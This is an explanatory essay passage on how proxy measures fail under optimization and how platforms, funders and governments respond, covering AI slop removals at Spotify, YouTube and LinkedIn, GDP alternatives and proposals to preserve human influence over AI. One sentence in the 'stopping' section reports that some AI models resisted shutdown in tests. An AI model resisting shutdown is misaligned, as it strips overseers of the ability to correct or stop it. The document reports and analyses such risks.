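The rule depends on a feature's sensitivity, which is how much true utility rises for each extra unit of resources put into it. At any moment, the proxy should cover only the most and least sensitive features, while all the others stay fixed. The optimizer then moves resources from the least sensitive feature to the most sensitive one. As the features change, different ones become the most and least sensitive, and the proxy should switch to those. If Compactness holds, this process leads to the best state the resources allow.

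On their recommendation website, where the squares of the four features can add up to at most 100, an extra unit of resources adds 1/(2v) to true utility if v is the feature's current value. Suppose the site starts with plenty of revenue and little community well-being:

| Step | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 18.0 |
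| Trade revenue for well-being | 5.8 | 4 | 4 | 5.8 | 19.7 |
| Trade revenue for diversity | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5.8 | 19.8 |
| Trade well-being for quality | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20.0 |

(The table completes each trade before choosing the next pair. The actual rule would switch pairs sooner, but it ends in the same place.)

Neth objects that the rule requires people to measure what the proxy was meant to replace. The site's designers left out well-being because they couldn't measure it. To follow the rule, they would need to know the current level of well-being and the value of increasing it, relative to revenue. If they knew that about every feature, they could maximize true utility directly. They would also have to hold diversity steady during the first trade, again without a way to measure it.

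This means the rule can't be used as a recipe, but rough knowledge can still help. To make the first trade, someone only has to judge that well-being is scarce and revenue is plentiful, and an editor can often tell that fact-checking has become scarce without measuring it. Neth accepts that changing the proxy sometimes avoids failure. But AI may make each new measure stop working sooner, since a system that tries thousands of strategies will find the loopholes faster.

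### Using several measures at once

A news site could judge its writers by clicks, new subscriptions and the number of corrections it has to publish. A writer who drew clicks with false stories would then score badly on corrections. Using more measures also leaves less out. On the recommendation website, maximizing one feature gives a true utility of 10, maximizing two gives 14.1, maximizing three gives 17.3 and maximizing all four gives 20.

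With three measures, however, the fourth feature still falls to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to anything the measures all leave out, so adding indicators of other things won't protect well-being if nobody can measure it. Neth makes the same point about sets of proxies in general.

Measures can also share errors. Suppose there are k measures, each with an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two correlate at ρ. The error variance of their average is

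σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If ten measures have unrelated errors, the error variance of their average is a tenth of σ². If the errors correlate at 0.5, it is 55% of σ², and adding more measures cannot bring it below half. Clicks, comments and shares probably have closely related errors, because an infuriating post can raise all three. Asking users what they want to see would add more information, because surveys go wrong in different ways.

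Somebody also has to decide what to do when the measures disagree. Combining them into a weighted sum creates another single number to optimize, while keeping them separate lets a manager report only the ones that improved.

### Stopping when things get worse

In what Neth calls "chill optimization", people optimize the best proxy they have until true utility starts to fall, then look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, not by how much. They may never reach the best state, and may not even improve on where they started, because true utility could start falling immediately.

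A short delay in noticing that a measure has stopped working needn't be a disaster. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n, going k times as far as the ideal distance leaves k(2 − k) of the greatest possible gain. Going 10% too far loses 1% of the gain, going 50% too far loses a quarter, and going twice as far loses all of it. Delay is more dangerous when the harm takes years to appear, as it might with code that nobody can maintain. A decline can also have causes other than the measure, so people might give up a measure that was helping.

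People also need the power to stop using a measure once they notice it has failed. The officials in Hanoi saw rats without tails and could cancel the bounty. Facebook's researchers saw that the 2018 ranking favored angry posts, but they had to convince executives. Scientists can all see that counting papers works badly, but no single university can end the practice. Neth points out that an AI system might resist attempts to switch it off. Some current models have done so in tests, though it is unclear how much of this was role-play.

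### Spotify's removals

A platform is in a better position than a university, because it decides what to host, recommend and pay for. In September 2025, Spotify, which has a catalog of a little over 100 million tracks, announced that it had removed more than 75 million "spammy" tracks in the previous 12 months. But the spam tactics it described include duplicates and artificially short tracks, which people can make without AI, so the figure isn't a count of AI music.

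In October 2026 Spotify again reported more than 75 million removals. According to EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026), it didn't say what period this covered, so the two totals may overlap. Spotify also said it had kept more than 50 million tracks out of recommendations in 2026, without necessarily deleting them.

Paul (2026) reports in *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’* that Spotify found many of these tracks by looking at what listeners skipped or ignored. This is a better use of engagement data, since a skip is decent evidence that a listener didn't want a song. But skips could also count against a demanding piece by an unknown composer, which is probably why Spotify combines them with upload patterns and AI detectors. When Spotify announced its spam filter, it promised to introduce it cautiously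 to avoid penalizing the wrong people, but it gave no error rate.

A count of deleted tracks also can't show whether musicians or listeners gained. If nobody had played the 75 million tracks, deleting them wouldn't have changed anyone's royalties. The share of royalties that went to spam before and after the removals would be much more informative.

Removing tracks also doesn't remove the reward for making them. Spotify still pays for genuine streams of AI music, while Tidal, a smaller rival, pays nothing for music that is almost completely AI-generated, according to Houghton (2026) in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*. Changing the pay wouldn't stop all AI use either. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) models a platform that pays creators whose work passes a threshold, and finds that some creators still prefer to use AI whatever the threshold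 and the payment.

### Did YouTube close 130,000 channels?

Reports that YouTube removed 130,000 low-quality channels in six months come from a paper by Google researchers. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that closed 50,000 clusters containing 130,000 channels on "a major Online Video Platform". Outlook Respawn notes that Google hasn't confirmed that this was YouTube. YouTube responded that academic research doesn't reflect all the safeguards it uses, according to 凤凰网's *先生成后治理 美媒：AI垃圾内容泛滥成灾 科技巨头也坐不住了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report.

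The system looks for groups of accounts that seem to have a common origin, rather than judging one video at a time. It then checks whether the accounts in a group fill in the same template and publish faster than a person could. If enough of them do, it closes the whole group.

Appeals reversed fewer than 1% of the closures, according to Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels*, which notes that 1% of 50,000 clusters would still be 500. The number of mistakes could be far higher, because some owners never appeal and others lose. If owners appealed one in five wrongful cluster closures and won half of those appeals, 500 reversals would mean 5,000 mistakes. PPC Land reports that YouTube reviews only one appeal per closed channel and that the owner must submit it within a year.

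The clusters averaged 2.6 channels, and a small company with three honest channels may well use the same template and upload schedule for all of them. In another version of the paper, Liu, Tan and Liu (2026) leave out the 130,000 closures and report a test on 16,250 candidate channels a week, with a false positive rate below 0.05%. That would be at most about eight channels a week, which is reassuring if the researchers labeled the test channels correctly.

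YouTube has acted against some large channels. Fstoppers reports that 16 channels with 4.7 billion views between them disappeared or lost their videos around January 2026. Bandar Apna Dost, the channel with the animated monkey, has since lost its place in YouTube's payment program. But in March, DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) described more than two dozen channels that published AI-generated political news, some of it invented. Many of their views may date from before January, but YouTube had left these channels up when it removed the others.

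### LinkedIn's button

In July 2026 LinkedIn added a "seems like AI slop" button that lets users report posts. Fortune reports that people clicked it more than a million times in the first two weeks, and that the company said views of what it classed as slop had fallen by 40% in a few weeks. LinkedIn doesn't delete these posts but often shows them only to the author's direct contacts, according to Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop*.

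The 40% fall is closer to a measured effect than any of Spotify's or Google's figures, but it relies on LinkedIn's own classifier. Measured views of slop fall when the ranking hides it, but also when authors learn to write posts the classifier misses. GPTZero's detector still classified a larger share of LinkedIn posts as AI-written after July than in March, but some of those posts may be useful, so this doesn't contradict LinkedIn's figure. LinkedIn could learn more by turning the filter off for some randomly chosen users and asking users with and without it how good their feed was.

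TechCentral.ie reports that the company doesn't reveal exactly how flags affect a post's reach, though it plans to tell authors when other members flag their posts. This secrecy makes the system harder to game, but authors also have a harder time contesting wrong decisions. When Substack introduced a detector, some writers complained that it labeled their own work as AI and left them to prove otherwise. According to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), Medium has people review every post its tools flag, which is slower but probably fairer.

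### Selling the tools and cleaning up after them

Many of the companies removing slop also help produce it. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) notes that TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram pay creators of slop and build AI tools for making content. Until recently, LinkedIn encouraged members to write with AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *LinkedIn cracks down on users posting ‘AI slop’ after previously encouraging it* (2026).

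A company that sells an AI generator has a reason to define slop in a way that excludes its own customers' output. Spotify plans to charge subscribers extra for a tool that makes AI covers and remixes. The songwriters and artists have to agree and will receive a share of the money, so these tracks are very different from spam. But Spotify will be selling one kind of AI music while deciding which kinds to recommend.

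The conflict of interest doesn't always stop platforms from acting. *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that LinkedIn withdrew its "enhance your post" tool and replaced it with one that only proofreads. A platform also loses money if people leave because they can't find anything worth reading. So companies have good reason to remove content that annoys users, but much less reason to remove content that keeps people watching without doing them any good.

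### Measuring a country by more than GDP

The 31 indicators that the UN's expert group wants to put beside GDP form a dashboard, which leaves each government to weigh them for itself. The UN's Human Development Index, which dates from 1990, combines three things into one number instead. Each has a score from 0 to 1, and

index = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

A country that scores 0.9 on health, 0.9 on income and 0.3 on education gets 0.62 on the index, compared with 0.70 under a simple average. The formula makes it hard to compensate for bad schools by getting richer. But the index leaves out free time and political freedom. Because it uses average income, it would probably have risen in the invented economy where GDP doubled while workers grew poorer.

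New indicators have rarely been shown to change a government's decision. Bhutan screens policies for their effect on Gross National Happiness. By one widely repeated account, most of a panel of 24 officials favored joining the World Trade Organization before the screening, and most opposed it afterward. New Zealand's 2019 "Wellbeing Budget" put NZ$1.9 billion into mental health, but an official inquiry had already called for better services, so the government might have spent the money anyway.

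A stronger case is Wales, where a 2015 law requires public bodies to consider the well-being of future generations. In 2019 the first minister rejected a motorway near Newport because of its cost and the harm to the environment, although a planning inspector had supported it. The commissioner who oversees the law had opposed the road. The law probably helped the road's opponents, but the cost alone might have been enough to stop it.

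By 2014, more than 70 Chinese counties and small cities, many of them poor or environmentally fragile, had reportedly stopped judging local leaders by GDP and were using measures such as poverty and pollution instead. Because their careers depend on the new indicators, officials have a reason to improve them, but also to falsify them, as some had done with growth figures.

### Protecting people's influence

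A government would not learn from any of these indicators that people were losing control of it. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure that loss of control directly. For the economy, they would track AI's share of GDP separately from labor and capital, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. In culture, they would track how much of the widely consumed content is made by people. In politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of laws and how far courts and security forces rely on AI.

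These would all be proxies too. A company could keep its share of human decisions at 100% by having someone approve each AI recommendation after ten seconds. Checking how often people reject a recommendation, and whether anything happens when they do, would reveal more.

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest limits on AI's influence, such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting AI ownership of assets. Governments could tax AI revenue progressively, then share the money out and subsidize human participation in important sectors. Workers in subsidized jobs would have less leverage than workers an employer needs, but a subsidized clerk or police officer could still see an abuse and refuse to take part.

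They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a limit costs a company, the more the company gains by evading it, and countries that adopt limits when others don't could fall behind.

Other proposals would make people more effective. Governments could develop faster and more representative ways of voting, and require AI-written laws to be understandable. Prediction markets, where people bet on what would happen under different policies, could give earlier warning of trouble. AI delegates could speak for people in negotiations too fast or complicated for them to follow. A delegate is only useful if it faithfully represents its user, so people would still face the problem of checking an AI's work.

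Kulveit and colleagues don't present this as a complete plan. They say nobody yet has a convincing picture of how a society could use very capable AI and still leave people with real influence. They call for research on how to align a whole civilization as well as individual AI systems. For now, their measurement proposals seem the most useful, because a country can adopt them cheaply without waiting for others.

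### Why nobody wants to go first

Most of the stronger remedies put whoever adopts them alone at a disadvantage. Suppose two news sites, A and B, each decide whether to chase clicks. The table shows invented figures for their yearly profits in millions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B drops clicks | B chases clicks |
|---|---|---|
| **A drops clicks** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A chases clicks** | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

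If B drops clicks, A earns 8 by chasing them and 6 by dropping them. If B chases clicks, A earns 4 by chasing them and 1 by dropping them. A therefore earns more by chasing clicks whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both chase clicks and earn 4 each, although each would earn 6 if both dropped them.

Now suppose a regulator charges each site that chases clicks. If the charge is more than $3 million, each site does better to stop chasing clicks, whatever the other does. If it is $2.5 million, each site stops only if it expects the other to stop too. Whether a weak rule works can therefore depend on whether companies trust one another to follow it. A funder could get the same results by paying sites that stop.

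Some changes don't need any of this. Hutchinson (2026) writes in *Can the apps stop AI slop?* that by August 2026 almost every large social platform was limiting AI content or considering it. Snapchat, for example, announced that it would stop recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed. No law made these companies act together. Each presumably expected to gain from removing things its users disliked, so the table doesn't describe their situation. The table fits better when a company would have to give up content that people keep clicking on.

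### Who could move everyone at once?

A law can bind every competitor at the same time. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) used 10,722 posts to study how platforms label AI content under EU law. Newer posts were more likely to have a label, and YouTube's labeling rate rose sharply for videos uploaded in the third quarter of 2026. The rise could reflect better detection, more honest creators or more AI videos.

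Labels also don't necessarily improve what people see. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) presents a model in which disclosure rules raise the average quality of content only if AI's work is worse than people's. If AI's work is better, the rules lower quality by discouraging creators from using it. A labeling law would still help users choose for themselves, but it wouldn't change what platforms reward.

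In music, the companies that deliver songs to the streaming services could apply the same rule on all of them at once. Spotify is working with distributors such as DistroKid and CD Baby on a shared standard for disclosing AI use, so that listeners would see the same information on every service. The standard relies on musicians to be honest, and Spotify acknowledges that musicians may have used AI on a song that has no AI credit. Deezer is offering its AI detector to other services, which could give them a common way to find undisclosed AI tracks.

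In science, a few large funders can change the measure because universities compete for their money. Britain's 2021 research assessment, which influences how much public money universities receive, required an average of only 2.5 pieces of work per full-time researcher over seven years, which expert panels then judged. A scientist with 40 thin papers had little advantage over one with a few good ones, and following the rule didn't put any university at a disadvantage, since all the others had to follow it too. The panels' judgment is still a proxy, and a university can still count papers when it hires, but extra papers are worth much less when the funder won't look at them. In mathematics, a funder could also ask for machine-checked proofs of results that mathematicians already consider important.

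Capping the number of applications is easier but does less, because it protects reviewers' time without changing what wins a grant. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health has accepted no more than six applications a year from each lead researcher, partly because AI made it easy to write many more.

Large advertisers could have a similar effect on the media. In 2014, the American advertising industry adopted a standard that counted a display ad as viewable only if at least half of it was on screen for a second. That gave websites a reason to stop putting ads where nobody would see them. But advertisers agreed to the standard because they were paying for ads nobody saw, and they have no comparable reason to insist on accurate articles. Public funders and subscribers are more likely to pay for accuracy, although they have far less money to spend on most news sites.

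Countries have no funder above them, so they would have to agree among themselves to limit AI's influence. A large market can sometimes act without such an agreement by making its rules a condition of doing business there. The EU, for example, applies its AI rules to foreign companies that serve people in Europe. This works as long as access to the market is worth more to a company than what it would gain by breaking the rules. European customers' spending depends largely on their wages, so the EU could lose some of this leverage if AI lowers them.
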